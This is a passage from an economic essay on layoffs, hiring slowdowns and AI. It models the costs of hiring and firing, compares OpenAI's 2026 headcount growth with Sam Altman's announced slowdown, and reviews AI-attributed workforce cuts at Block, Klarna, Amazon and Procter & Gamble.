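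In a company of 1,000 people, this means five layoffs and 26 additional resignations. Replacing those 26 people at $30,000 each would cost $780,000, or $156,000 per person laid off, more than twice the $70,000 in the example. Montreal Gazette's *Layoffs could launch stampede of staffers* quoted the researchers, who saw "a sad irony" in how a company might lay people off and then find itself understaffed.

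Putting $156,000 into the model would be rash, because layoffs may not have caused the whole difference. Companies in trouble tend both to lay people off and to lose people who see the trouble coming. Trevor and Nyberg found that lower commitment among employees accounted for at least part of the link between layoffs and resignations. The link was weaker at companies whose personnel practices tied people to the organisation or made its procedures seem fair. It was stronger at companies that helped people develop their careers, presumably because those employees could find other jobs more easily.

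The result sounds more dramatic in University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Layoffs That Don’t Break Your Company*, which says a 1% cut leads to a 31% relative increase in voluntary turnover. Companies without layoffs had a turnover rate of 10.4%, according to University of Wisconsin–Madison's *After Layoffs, There’s Survivor’s Guilt*, so the increase is about 3.2 percentage points. Doubling the cut from 0.5% to 1% therefore adds only about 0.6 points. Either the first few layoffs cause most of the increase, or companies that lay anyone off already differed from the rest.

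Kim, Kim and Park found a similar pattern in two years of data from 317 firms. Resignations rose with the size of the cut, but each additional layoff added fewer of them. They rose less at firms that tied pay to team or company performance. If the pattern holds, small cuts lead to more resignations per layoff than large ones, which gives an employer some reason to prefer one large cut to several small ones.

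Layoffs can also drive away the employees a company most wants to keep. One guess, published by Managerial Econ, is that the best people leave first because they have the best prospects elsewhere. Sima Sajjadiani of the University of British Columbia and two colleagues studied records of about a million employees at 1,620 stores of an American retail chain. Benefits Canada reported that resignations rose immediately after a layoff announcement. Among the top 40% of performers, attrition rose from about 1.5% to about 2% in the following six months, while weaker performers reacted less, according to Advisory Board (2023). Software engineers may differ from these shop workers, and those with several job offers might well react more strongly.

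Some of these resignations are welcome to a company that still has too many people, because each one replaces a further layoff. But the company would not have chosen these people to leave.

### What a layoff costs the worker

The person who loses the job usually bears a larger cost. *Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss* (Davis and von Wachter, 2011) used American Social Security records from 1974 to 2008 to follow men aged 50 or younger who lost their jobs after at least three years with the same employer. Their employers had at least 50 employees and made lasting workforce cuts of 30% or more, which companies mostly do through layoffs. The paper compared the men's later earnings with those of similar men who kept their jobs that year and for the next two.

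In the first year, the men who lost their jobs in good times earned 25% less than they otherwise would have, and those who lost them in recessions earned 39% less. Ten to twenty years later, the gap was still about 10% for the first group and 15% to 20% for the second. Over 20 years, with later losses discounted at 5% a year, the men lost an average of 1.4 years of previous earnings if unemployment was below 6% when they were laid off, and 2.8 years if it was above 8%.

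These figures describe long-serving men who lost their jobs in mass layoffs. Someone hired in a rush and dismissed a year later has less to lose, although Davis and von Wachter cite evidence that even people with less than three years in a job suffer noticeable losses. They also stress that many layoffs, perhaps most, cause little hardship. But the results support the part of Altman's warning about timing. A company that overhires in a boom and lays off the extra workers in a recession harms them about twice as much as one that lays them off while jobs are plentiful.

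The company pays almost none of this loss, which for a worker earning $100,000 is 1.4 years' earnings, or $140,000, twice the F in the example. Adding it to the company's own costs would lower the threshold from 0.4 to about 0.17. That overstates the case for waiting, because a person who isn't hired also loses something, possibly a year's pay.

Economists noticed this shifting of costs long before AI. In a comment on Glasner's post, Tom Walker points out that Oi took the idea of labour as a fixed cost from J. M. Clark, who was mainly concerned with society. In Clark's view, workers have to live whether or not they have work, so an employer that lays them off when sales fall passes the cost of supporting them on to others instead of saving it. Later employers bear some of the cost too, since people are 56% more likely to quit a job after their first layoff than before it, according to researchers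 at the Wisconsin School of Business.

### When hiring slowly is a mistake

In the model, an empty job costs the company only the worker's net value for a year. The cost is higher if a competitor uses that year to win customers who then stay with it. If losing those customers costs the company in the example another $30,000, it should hire as long as p is no higher than 0.7. In his lecture slides, Bloom lists such "growth options" among the ways uncertainty can encourage companies to act, because moving early secures the chance to expand if things go well. This probably applies to OpenAI, which has to compete with Google.

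The forecast of AI progress may also be wrong. If a company puts p, the chance that AI takes over the job, at 0.6 when it is really 0.1, it leaves the job empty and gives up $30,000 on average. A company that puts p at 0.1 when it is really 0.6 hires and loses $20,000 on average. Being too cautious is the more expensive mistake in this example. It is also easier to repeat, because a company can expect AI to take over the job "next year" every year. Altman admitted in May that he had expected job losses to come sooner than they did.

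AI can also make people more valuable, even if it later replaces them. An engineer who gets more done with a coding agent may add $60,000 a year above pay instead of $40,000, which raises the threshold from 0.4 to 0.6. So better AI raises both sides of the inequality, v and p. Altman predicted that demand for software would keep growing, which is a reason to expect a higher v, but he also warned about sudden progress, which is a reason to expect a higher p. He did not say how he weighed the two.

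A company has little reason to wait if layoffs are cheap. Bloom fitted his model to the accounts of 2,548 American companies and estimated that hiring or firing one person costs only 1.8% of annual wages, or about five days' pay. For a job that pays $150,000, that is $2,700 to hire and $2,700 to fire. A worker who adds $40,000 in one year is then worth hiring even if the job is certain to disappear the next. Bloom also found a fixed cost of about 2.1% of annual sales for changing the workforce at all. Estimates vary widely, and an older one he cites is as high as 25% of annual wages for skilled workers. If hiring and firing each cost that much, the total would be $75,000, and the company would do better to wait if the chance of the job disappearing were above 53%.

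The low estimate may be consistent with the research on resignations. Bloom inferred his costs from what companies did, so his estimate includes only the costs managers took into account. Sajjadiani and her colleagues concluded that employers vastly underestimate how departures affect the people who remain. If they are right, companies have been acting as though hiring and firing cost less than they do, and Altman's advice would be useful to them.

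Under this rule, beginners are the hardest to justify hiring. A junior employee might add only $5,000 above pay in the first year, while learning, and $60,000 in the second. With the same hiring and layoff costs, hiring this person makes money only if p is below about 0.27, compared with 0.4 for the experienced worker. The model also covers only two years, so it omits the value of juniors who later become senior people able to split up a job for an AI agent and check the result. A company that hires nobody for three years and loses 10% of its staff each year shrinks from 1,000 people to 729, none with less than three years' experience there.

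Each company may hope to let others train the next generation of workers and hire them later. If every company does this, nobody trains them. Oi noted that apprentices sometimes share the cost of training by accepting lower pay while they learn, which makes an employer more willing to invest in them. This arrangement works better for people who can afford to earn less.

Hiring slowly can be sensible for one company but can also do harm when every company does it. In a hypothetical economy of identical companies with 1,000 employees each, 100 people leave each company every year, 70 for a job at another company and 30 to retire. If the companies replace everyone, each hires 70 experienced people and 30 newcomers. If they all cut hiring by a fifth, to 80, and prefer people with experience, the 70 job changers still find work, but only 10 places remain for newcomers. The 20% cut in hiring removes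 two thirds of the jobs for people starting out, even though no company lays anyone off.

With openings scarce, some people who would otherwise change jobs would stay where they were. Bloom held the quit rate constant in his model but remarked that it would presumably fall after a shock. If it fell from 10% to 5%, the company that needed to shrink from 1,000 people to 800 would take more than four years instead of about two. If the company had to reach 800 within a year, it would have to lay off 150 people instead of 100. As more companies follow Altman's advice, each can rely less on attrition to avoid layoffs.

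## What OpenAI did with its own hiring

OpenAI kept hiring in 2026, as Altman had said it would, but evidence from outside the company suggests that it grew faster rather than more slowly. In March the Financial Times reported that OpenAI planned to grow from about 4,500 employees to about 8,000 by the end of the year, citing two unnamed people with direct knowledge of the plan. OpenAI did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to Tetley.

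### The plan for 8,000 employees

The plan meant adding 3,500 people, an increase of 78%. The Financial Times put that at about 12 people a day, according to Business Chief's *Inside OpenAI's Plans to Keep Pace with Competitors*. This is right if weekends count, but OpenAI would have to add about 17 people per working day. Both figures are for net growth, so if 10% of the staff leave each year, OpenAI would have to hire about 4,000 people to grow by 3,500.

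Most of the new employees were to work in product development, engineering, research and sales. Capacity's *OpenAI to double workforce to 8,000 amid industry layoffs* (2026) reported that OpenAI was also recruiting more specialists in "technical ambassadorship", who help companies use its tools. To make room, the company had taken more offices in San Francisco, bringing its total there to over a million square feet. That is more than 220 square feet for each of its 4,500 employees, even if all of them worked in the city. The offices are stronger evidence of OpenAI's plans than two unnamed sources, because the company has to pay for the space whether or not it hires more people.

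Reporters attributed the plan to competition. Business Chief named Google, whose chatbot was gaining everyday users, and Claude's maker, Anthropic, which was gaining business customers. According to data from the payments start-up Ramp, cited by Futurism, businesses were three times as likely to choose Anthropic as OpenAI, a major reversal from a year earlier. An OpenAI spokesman called it "insane" to work out market share from Ramp's data, since large companies do not pay for multimillion-dollar contracts by credit card.

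That is a fair objection to the number, but OpenAI's managers were behaving as though the problem was real. Peers reported in *OpenAI, Musk and Focus* that Fidji Simo, OpenAI's head of applications, had told staff to refocus on business customers and cut down on "side quests". She also said the company was acting as if it were in a code red, the term Altman had used in December.

### How fast OpenAI had been growing

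Whether growing to 8,000 employees would be fast or slow depends on OpenAI's earlier headcount, which the company does not appear to publish regularly. The best early figure comes from November 2023, when the board dismissed Altman and reinstated him five days later, after 745 of the company's 770 employees signed a letter threatening to resign. The essay *OpenAI 2024-2025* (2026) recounts the episode.

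For the next two years there are only conflicting estimates of OpenAI's headcount. SQ Magazine collected an estimate of 3,531 for September 2024 and estimates of 2,659 and 6,400 for July 2025. It also gave an undated figure of about 7,077 that includes contractors. Unify's *How Many People Work at OpenAI?* (2026) still listed 2,659 in April 2026, so some data firms evidently keep old numbers on their pages.

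The figure of 4,500 is better supported. *OpenAI*, an organisation chart by Palazzolo, Muppidi and Gardizy for The Information, included roughly the same number on 26 March and still did when The Information updated it on 16 July.

OpenAI's own staff figures cover single offices. Its British subsidiary had an average of 110 staff in 2025, according to accounts reported by Ingham (2026) in *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025*.

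| Date | Staff | Kind of figure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | 770 | Commentator's account | *OpenAI 2024-2025* |
| September 2024 | 3,531 | Outside estimate | SQ Magazine |
| July 2025 | 2,659 or 6,400 | Outside estimates | SQ Magazine |
| 2025, average | 110 (UK only) | Company accounts | Ingham |
| March 2026 | About 4,500 | Press report | Tetley; Palazzolo and colleagues |
| July 2026 | About 4,500 | Press report, perhaps out of date | The Information |
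| End of 2026 | About 8,000 | Plan, from a press report | Tetley |

From November 2023 to March 2026, OpenAI added about 3,730 people, or just over four a day, an average growth rate of 113% a year. The plan called for 12 a day, almost three times as many, which works out at 109% a year, nearly the same percentage growth as before. Neither measure shows the dramatic slowdown Altman announced.

An average over 28 months can hide changes in the rate of growth. If OpenAI had 3,531 employees in September 2024, it added only about 54 a month between then and March 2026. If it had 2,659 in July 2025, it added about 230 a month. The plan required more than 370 a month, which is faster than either rate. The estimate of 6,400 must count different people, since otherwise OpenAI would have lost 1,900 employees in eight months without anyone noticing. SQ Magazine also reported that OpenAI hired up to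 50 people a week at its busiest, in late 2023 and early 2024, compared with the 86 or so a week that the plan required.

### The months around the town hall

The only regular headcount series comes from the workforce data firm Revelio Labs. Its *How many employees does OpenAI Foundation have?* estimates headcount for every quarter from mid-2023 to mid-2026. The last two columns below are calculated from those estimates.

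| Quarter | Estimated headcount | People added | Growth in the quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2025 | 5,113 | 388 | 8.2% |
| Q2 2025 | 5,687 | 574 | 11.2% |
| Q3 2025 | 6,413 | 726 | 12.8% |
| Q4 2025 | 7,450 | 1,037 | 16.2% |
| Q1 2026 | 8,532 | 1,082 | 14.5% |
| Q2 2026 | 10,021 | 1,489 | 17.5% |

Revelio Labs' headcounts for OpenAI are much too high if the press reports are right. It estimates 8,532 people for the quarter in which the Financial Times reported 4,500. It may be counting contractors, or people who only name OpenAI in an online profile. It also classifies OpenAI under financial services, and its *How many employees work at OpenAI OpCo?* lists a separate OpenAI entity with 464 staff.

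The trend also calls for caution, because the gap between the estimate and the reported headcount has changed over time. At the end of 2023 the estimate was four times the 770 people who worked at OpenAI during the dispute over Altman, but by early 2026 it was less than twice the press figure. Neighbouring quarters should still be easier to compare than distant years.

OpenAI added more people in the second quarter of 2026, and grew by a higher percentage, than in any other quarter in the series. In the first quarter, when Altman spoke, it added slightly more people than in the quarter before, but its growth rate fell from 16.2% to 14.5%. That fall is not a good defence of his statement. New employees often start months after the company decides to hire them, so a slowdown that began in January should have been easier to see in the second quarter than in the first.

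OpenAI's job advertisements also increased, from 245 new ones a month in 2025 to 456 a month in the first half of 2026, by Revelio Labs' count. FirstIn's *OpenAI hiring trends*, a page that tracks the company's job board, listed 749 open positions in 33 teams on 21 August. That is less than half of the 1,649 active postings in Revelio Labs' data, perhaps because Revelio Labs counts a job again when it appears on another site.

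However, job advertisements are a poor measure of how many people a company wants to hire. The oldest one on FirstIn's list, for a safety researcher, had been up for more than three years, and five of the ten oldest were for software engineers. OpenAI probably keeps such advertisements up to hire several people through each or to collect applications, rather than to fill a single position. The openings Oleg asked about in January may have been of this kind, which would make them weak evidence that OpenAI was hiring quickly at the time.

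### Did OpenAI reach 8,000?

There seems to be no public answer, nor any report that OpenAI changed the target. If The Information's July figure was up to date, the company had not grown in almost four months, although the plan required about 1,400 more people by then. In that case, Altman's slowdown happened, and the Financial Times described a plan that OpenAI did not carry out. But Revelio Labs found rapid growth in the same months, so it is more likely that The Information updated other parts of the chart and left the old number in place.

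Whether OpenAI was on course for 8,000 employees depends on whether one uses Revelio Labs' estimate of its growth rate or of the number of people it added. It needed about 5,740 employees by the end of June. If it grew from 4,500 by the estimated 17.5% in the second quarter, it had about 5,290 and was behind. If it added the estimated 1,489 people, it had about 5,990 and was ahead. Revelio Labs overestimates the number of employees, so it may well overestimate the number of new ones too, which makes the lower result somewhat more plausible.

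OpenAI may give a definite headcount when it prepares to list its shares, since companies normally state how many people they employ in the prospectus. It filed confidentially for a listing on 8 June, and its finance chief, Sarah Friar, told employees in August that it was aiming to list by 2027, according to Sacra, a firm that researches private companies.

Other news from the summer suggests that OpenAI was still expanding. In July it said it would more than triple the staff of its European headquarters in Dublin to 350, as The News International's *OpenAI to expand Dublin workforce threefold as European operations grow* (2026) reported. The expansion would add more than 230 jobs in research, engineering and business operations, or about 7% of the increase in the March plan.

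OpenAI was also hiring well-known people from other companies. *OpenAI 5 Huge Hires From Google, Meta, OpenClaw And ServiceNow In 2026* (Haranas, 2026) lists the head of marketing at ServiceNow, a business software company; the head of Google Cloud's partner programmes; and the creator of OpenClaw, a popular AI agent. The first two know how to sell to large companies. *OpenAI hires Trump's AI architect and Google's Shazeer* (Dina, 2026) reports that later in June OpenAI hired Shazeer from Google, and then Dean Ball, the architect of President Trump's AI Action Plan, to lead a new policy team. A few such hires make little difference to headcount, but people like this usually build teams.

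Some of the growth came from buying companies. In March OpenAI agreed to buy Promptfoo, which makes tools for testing the security of AI agents, and announced plans to buy Astral, which makes tools for Python programmers. Tetley, who reported both deals, did not say how many people either company employed. Even a tenth of the planned increase of 3,500 would be 350 people, which would be a lot for two start-ups of this sort, so most of the increase would have had to come through ordinary hiring.

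OpenAI was also negotiating a joint venture with private equity firms to get more businesses to use its software. If the venture employs its own staff, they may not count towards the 8,000, even though they would do the kind of work OpenAI wanted more people for.

### Closures and departures

OpenAI does not appear to have carried out a mass layoff in 2026. It did shut down Sora, its video app, in March to cut costs and free up computing power, and in April several executives left, including Peebles, who had led the work on Sora (Quartz, 2026). Sora had been using about $1 million of computing a day. A year of that would pay the salaries of about 2,400 people at the average of $153,030 that Revelio Labs estimates for OpenAI. In the same month that it shut down Sora, OpenAI was planning to hire thousands of people.

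In August OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a restructuring (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process*). The team assessed whether OpenAI's models could cause catastrophes. Disbanding a team leads to layoffs only if the company has no other work for its members.

In October OpenAI parted ways with three researchers who, it said, had broken its rules on handling sensitive information (CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*). OpenAI gave this as the reason, so these were not layoffs.

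### Explaining the apparent contradiction

Commentators in March mostly compared the plan with what other companies were doing. Semafor's *OpenAI to nearly double headcount this year* (2026) contrasted it with a weak American job market in which more companies were laying people off or pausing hiring, often citing AI. Capacity drew the same contrast with technology and telecoms companies. Futurism came closer to pointing out the contradiction, saying the plan might be a "striking counterpoint" to the idea that AI had freed companies from relying on human staff. But none of Futurism, Semafor or Tetley mentioned that Altman had announced a dramatic slowdown in hiring eight weeks earlier.

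Futurism also took the hiring as a sign that OpenAI was alarmed about its competitors. In January, Tangermann had written on the same site that slower hiring might mean OpenAI was short of money. Both readings could be correct, but if slow and fast hiring both count as signs of trouble, no one can tell from hiring news whether OpenAI is in trouble.

OpenAI does not seem to have explained the change. Altman's later remark to CNBC about heavy users of AI hiring more fits OpenAI, but it does not explain why he expected the opposite of his own company in January.

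The simplest explanation is that OpenAI changed its plan. A person familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that the company had suddenly "kind of rotated on its axis" because of the unexpected success of coding models like Anthropic's. Demand was also rising quickly. When OpenAI announced its new funding in late February, it said that weekly Codex users had more than tripled since the start of the year, to 1.6 million, and that over 9 million paying business users relied on ChatGPT. Under the hire-or-wait rule, both developments mean that OpenAI loses more by leaving a job empty.

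The timing doesn't quite fit this explanation. Companies usually take months to find and fit out large offices, so OpenAI had probably begun preparing for more staff before Altman spoke. Revelio Labs' estimates also show no real slowdown that OpenAI could have reversed in March. Altman may have been describing an intention that his managers had not yet acted on and then dropped when competition got worse.

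Most listeners would have taken Altman's words as a comparison with OpenAI's past growth, but he may have meant that the company would grow more slowly than it had once planned. If OpenAI had earlier planned for 12,000 employees by the end of 2026, 8,000 would be a sharp reduction. There is no evidence of such a plan.

Another possibility is that AI saved work in some departments while others needed more people. An AI agent can write code for a customer, but someone still has to persuade the customer's managers to buy it and fit it into their systems. Revelio Labs found that sales and marketing grew faster than any other part of OpenAI's workforce, by 29.2%. Revelio does not give the period for that figure, but it must be shorter than six months, because Revelio estimates that the whole workforce grew by 35% in the first half of the year.

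OpenAI was still under pressure to sell. By August Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion, compared with about $40 billion for OpenAI, and Altman admitted to "some missteps", according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s Reset* (2026). In December OpenAI was reportedly telling employees to focus on raising short-term revenue instead of attracting more users, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Wants Workers Focused on Revenue Growth Ahead of IPO* (2026).

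This explains the sales jobs but not the rest of the plan, which also included many engineers and researchers, the people whose work Codex was supposed to speed up most. AI may still have reduced the number of engineers OpenAI needed for a given amount of work. The company then decided to do much more work. That would fit Altman's forecast that demand for software would keep growing. It would also mean that he was right about productivity in January but wrong to conclude that OpenAI would grow more slowly.

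The most likely explanation seems to be that OpenAI changed its plans and increasingly needed people who deal with customers. OpenAI has not confirmed the Financial Times report or published its headcount, which makes this explanation less certain.

OpenAI's willingness to hire is more striking because its employees are so expensive. The 110 people at its British subsidiary cost £258 million in 2025, mostly in salaries and share awards, or about £2.3 million each. At that rate, 3,500 more people would cost over £8 billion a year. The real amount would be lower if the British office has an unusual number of highly paid researchers, and share awards don't use up cash as salaries do. Even at a somewhat lower figure, OpenAI must expect a lot from each new employee.

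OpenAI kept hiring, as Altman advised, and has apparently avoided mass layoffs, but it does not seem to have hired more slowly. If it did reach 8,000 employees, it also took the risk he described. At 10% annual attrition, 800 of them would leave within a year. If AI made half of the 3,500 new jobs unnecessary in that time, OpenAI would still have to lay off about 950 people, even if it stopped hiring.

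## Companies that cut staff and gave AI as a reason

OpenAI appears to have avoided mass layoffs, but other employers have cut staff and cited AI. On 26 February 2026, exactly a month after Altman's town hall, the American payments company Block announced that it would shrink from over 10,000 people to just under 6,000. Its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, gave AI as the reason, writing in Block's *Q4 2025 Shareholder Letter* that a much smaller team using the company's AI tools could "do more and do it better".

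### Block's single large cut

Block runs Square, which handles payments for shops, and Cash App, which serves consumers. Its gross profit in the last quarter of 2025 was 24% higher than a year earlier, and it raised its 2026 forecast in the same letter. Dorsey predicted that most companies would make similar changes within a year, and said he would rather act "on our own terms" than be forced into it. Kurtenbach (2026) reported that the shares rose more than 20% before the market opened the next day.

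Block grew from a few thousand employees in 2019 to a peak of around 13,000, according to *Block’s CFO explains the AI leaps over 18 months* (Estrada, 2026). Dorsey admitted that the company "over-hired during COVID", partly because it built separate organisations for Square and Cash App. He said it had corrected this in 2024, and that blaming the layoffs on overhiring alone ignored Block's expansion into lending and banking.

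Amrita Ahuja, Block's finance chief, told Estrada that critics should look at gross profit per employee. It stayed at about $500,000 from 2019 while the company grew, then rose to $750,000 in 2024 and $1 million in 2025. Block's targets implied about $2 million in 2026. But when Ahuja spoke in March 2026, Block had been using goose, the AI agent she put at the centre of the strategy, for only about 18 months, so most of the rise to $750,000 probably came before it. The jump to $2 million comes mostly from the layoffs. If Block had kept its 10,205 employees and met the same profit target, the figure would have been about $1.2 million.

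Dorsey said that he and his colleagues tried the latest AI models over the Christmas holidays and came back convinced that the company had to change. Burleigh (2026), in *Twitter cofounder Jack Dorsey breaks down his thought process*, names the models as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's Codex 5.3. Neither came out until February, so Dorsey and his colleagues had probably used the previous versions. They worked out the smallest staff that could keep the service running and satisfy regulators, then how many people they needed to deliver the growth they had promised investors. The layoffs came about three weeks after the idea. Ahuja called the cut part of "a two-year journey" and "not an overnight decision". Both accounts may be right if Block had been looking for savings for two years and chose the size of the cut in three weeks.

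Block's managers kept some extra people in case they had miscalculated, and Dorsey admitted that they had miscalculated. Business Today's *Jack Dorsey-led Block rehires a few laid-off employees* (2026) reported that Block rehired about four laid-off employees within weeks, and that one of them said the company had attributed the layoff to a "clerical error". Four people out of more than 4,000 is too few to show that Block cut too many jobs.

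By August, Dorsey was telling investors that Block developed and shipped products faster than before (Adams, *Block's Dorsey evangelizes AI reorganization for financial services*, 2026). In the third quarter, the company spent 11% less on product development than a year earlier, while gross profit rose 22%. The Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒 took this as a sign that AI was making up for the staff cuts (*金融科技巨頭單季毛利衝 32 億美元 多西推企業 AI 搶市*, 2026). 24/7 Wall St. credited the higher operating profit almost entirely to Cash App's lending, which grew by 40% to $19 billion in the quarter, but named rising loan losses as the drawback (*Block (XYZ) Q3 2026*, 2026).

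Gross profit had been growing by 24% before the cut, so the growth rate hardly changed. That is a good result for a company that had just cut two fifths of its staff, and it rules out the worst predictions. It doesn't show whether AI took over the work or much of it was unnecessary. Lending can also keep growing for some time on products that former employees built.

Dorsey's explanation has also broadened. Qué!'s *Jack Dorsey despidos* (2026) reported in December that he blamed a chain of command that slowed information, and wanted a company with fewer bosses. Companies were removing layers of management long before they had AI, though Dorsey may believe that AI makes those bosses unnecessary. In the autumn Block launched Builderlab, which offers its internal AI tools to other businesses, so Dorsey, like Altman, now profits if employers take his advice.

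### Klarna's hiring stop

Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay in instalments, shrank by a similar proportion without a comparable mass layoff. It had laid off about 10% of its staff in May 2022, before ChatGPT existed, citing inflation and the war in Ukraine. In late 2023 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, stopped most hiring because he expected AI to do more of the work, and let the headcount fall as people left. Klarna went from 5,527 employees at the end of 2022 to 2,907 by the autumn of 2025, a fall of 47%, or about 21% a year. That rate is within the range of American quit rates that Bloom cites, so Klarna could plausibly have shrunk this much by replacing almost none of the people who left.

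In early 2024 Klarna introduced a customer service assistant built on OpenAI's technology. Klarna said the assistant handled two thirds of customer chats in its first month and did the work of 700 full-time agents. Most of those agents worked for outside contractors and were not Klarna employees, so the assistant accounts for little of the 47% drop in headcount, although Klarna credited AI with helping in other departments.

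In May 2025 Siemiatkowski said Klarna had focused too much on cost and the quality of service had suffered. The company began hiring customer service staff again, in a pilot scheme with flexible remote work, so that customers could always reach a human. Klarna kept using its AI assistant, although many commentators took the hiring as a retreat from AI, and by November it said the assistant was doing the work of 853 full-time agents. Klarna had apparently found that customers wanted a person for some problems, and it could correct its mistake by hiring a few people.

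Klarna's policy was closer to a hiring freeze than to Altman's "hire more slowly but keep hiring". The company also shared some of the savings with employees who stayed. By its own figures, average pay per employee rose by about 60% in three years.

### One early cut or years of slow hiring?

Dorsey argued against repeated layoffs, not against slow hiring. "Repeated rounds of cuts are destructive to morale", he told employees in a note quoted by NewsX, and he thought they also damaged customers' and shareholders' trust in a company. Ahuja described the same choice, between one "bold, decisive" restructuring and a series of smaller cuts that would force Block to keep reorganising. Kim, Kim and Park found that each additional layoff leads to fewer extra resignations, which gives some support to making one large cut.

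Block's employees had already been through several rounds of job cuts before the large one in February. Bloomberg's *Jack Dorsey's Block Slashes Nearly Half Its Staff in AI Bet* (2026) described "rolling job eliminations", often tied to annual performance reviews. Less than three weeks before the February cut, Mascarenhas and Mason (2026) reported that up to 10% of the staff could lose their jobs in the latest reviews.

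Altman's advice is for a company that has not yet overhired, but Dorsey had to decide what to do with people he already employed. If Block had shrunk at Klarna's pace, it would have taken about two and a quarter years to get down to 6,000 employees. It would have paid for roughly 4,400 years of unneeded work in that time, or nearly $900 million at an assumed $200,000 per employee a year. The restructuring cost about $495 million, or almost $120,000 for each person who left. The cut was therefore cheaper, provided that all 4,200 jobs were unnecessary from the start. If half the work still needed doing, waiting would have wasted much less money and given the company time to learn which jobs to keep.

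For the workers, slow hiring is better as long as attrition can reduce staff enough, because nobody has to leave. An early cut does less harm only if the layoffs are coming anyway and would otherwise come at a worse time. Dorsey made this point on a podcast, saying that he did not want to do it "with our backs against a wall" and that acting early let the company be more generous. Block employees laid off in February received 20 weeks' salary plus a week for each year of service, six months of health insurance and $5,000. Somebody with five years at Block got 25 weeks' pay, about a third of the 1.4 years of earnings that long-serving men in Davis and von Wachter's study lost when they were laid off while jobs were plentiful. In a recession the men's loss was twice as large, and a company in trouble might have paid much less severance.

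If Dorsey's forecast is right and most companies cut staff in the same year, early cuts also help the people laid off, because they face less competition for the remaining vacancies. This can't be a general argument for early cuts, since not every company can go first.

The case for a single early cut is therefore strongest when a company is certain that it has more surplus staff than attrition can remove, and the job market is likely to get worse. Block knew that it had overhired during the pandemic, but its belief that a much smaller company could do more rested on recent experience with AI and on a forecast. Slower hiring from 2020 on would have prevented much of the problem, so Block is a good example of the outcome Altman warned about, even though it did most of the hiring before anyone there could have known what AI would do.

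### Amazon's changing explanations

Amazon cut jobs in repeated rounds, which Dorsey said he wanted to avoid. It doubled its workforce to 1.6 million between the end of 2019 and the end of 2021, mostly in warehouses but also in offices, then cut 27,000 jobs in late 2022 and 2023. On 28 October 2025 it announced 14,000 more cuts among its roughly 350,000 corporate employees. On 28 January 2026, two days after Altman's town hall, it announced another 16,000. The last two rounds together came to almost 9% of its corporate staff.

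In June 2025 Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told employees that he expected AI to reduce the corporate workforce over the next few years. Beth Galetti, the head of human resources, also mentioned AI when she announced the October cuts. She called it the most transformative technology since the internet and said Amazon needed a leaner organisation to keep up. Two days later Jassy told investors that the reason for the cuts was culture, because fast growth had left the company with too many layers of management. He said the cuts were not driven by money, or really by AI, at least not yet. In January Galetti again wrote about layers and bureaucracy, and told staff that Amazon did not plan to make broad cuts every few months.

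These statements can be reconciled. Amazon may have expected AI to speed up its competitors and cut managers so that it could react faster, even though it had no software to do the managers' work. In that case, AI was a motive for the cuts but did not replace the people. Jassy may also have wanted to calm employees who took Galetti's message to mean that AI had replaced them.

American employers blamed AI for 54,836 announced job cuts in 2025. Amazon's October round equals a quarter of that total, but whether it should be included depends on whether one accepts the announcement or what Jassy said two days later.

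Amazon planned to spend about $200 billion in 2026, much of it on data centres for AI. If each of the 30,000 laid-off employees cost $200,000 a year, the layoffs would save $6 billion a year, or 3% of the planned spending. Like OpenAI, Amazon could cover very little of its computing costs with savings on salaries.

### Procter & Gamble's plan for 2030

In the second half of 2026, companies outside the technology industry began to give AI as a reason for job cuts. Procter & Gamble, the American maker of Pampers and Gillette razors, said in November that it would cut its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030, citing AI among the reasons, according to Human Resources Director's *AI job cuts near 21,000, the highest monthly total since May* (2026). The insurer Allstate also cited AI when it cut staff, in a month when American insurers announced more job cuts than in any other month on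 record.

Procter & Gamble's workforce grew slowly, from about 97,000 in 2019 to 109,000 in 2025, or about 2% a year. In June 2025 it announced that it would cut up to 7,000 office jobs over two years. The new plan concerns the people who make and move its products, while Altman mostly had white-collar jobs in mind. Factories were replacing workers with machines long before ChatGPT, so it is hard for an outsider to tell how much of the plan depends on recent AI.

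With such a slow schedule, the company may not have to lay off many people. If it hires no one, it will shrink by 20% in four years if 5.4% of its staff leave each year, and by 30% if 8.5% leave. Many manufacturers lose people faster than that. But some plants may close, and attrition elsewhere won't help the people who work there. Still, announcing a target four years ahead gives staff time to retrain or look for other work, which Block's employees did not have.

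### Did AI cause the cuts?

Some of these companies may have been AI washing, blaming AI for layoffs they would have made anyway. Citing AI makes managers seem to be preparing for the future and spares them from admitting mistakes such as overhiring or weak sales. Rogelberg reported that Martha Gimbel, who runs the Yale Budget Lab, an economic research centre, thinks companies use AI to cover for shrinking margins and revenue after they failed to cope with cautious consumers and geopolitical tensions. Block's 20% share price rise gives other managers a further reason to mention AI. For a company worth tens of billions of dollars, that gain is far more than the half billion that the restructuring cost.

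A profitable company may still have too many people, so good profits don't settle whether AI was the reason for its layoffs. A more useful question is whether the company can name the work that AI took over. Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) similarly says that a plan that doesn't identify the work it redesigns looks much like ordinary cost cutting.

Klarna passes this test for customer service, but not for its whole decline in headcount. Block passes in part. Ahuja cited a credit-risk model that used to take three months to build and now took a fraction of that time, and she said engineers' productivity had risen by 40% since September. If engineers produce 40% more, the same output requires 29% fewer of them, but Block cut its whole staff by more than 40% and planned to grow. Amazon gave no comparable examples when it announced its cuts, and Jassy denied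 that AI was the main cause. AI probably played the largest part at Klarna, while AI and earlier overhiring probably both contributed at Block.

### What Altman said about layoffs after January

At the February summit in India where he distinguished AI washing from real displacement, Altman also said he expected AI's effect on jobs to become "palpable" in the next few years. He thought people would find new kinds of work, as they had after earlier technological revolutions.

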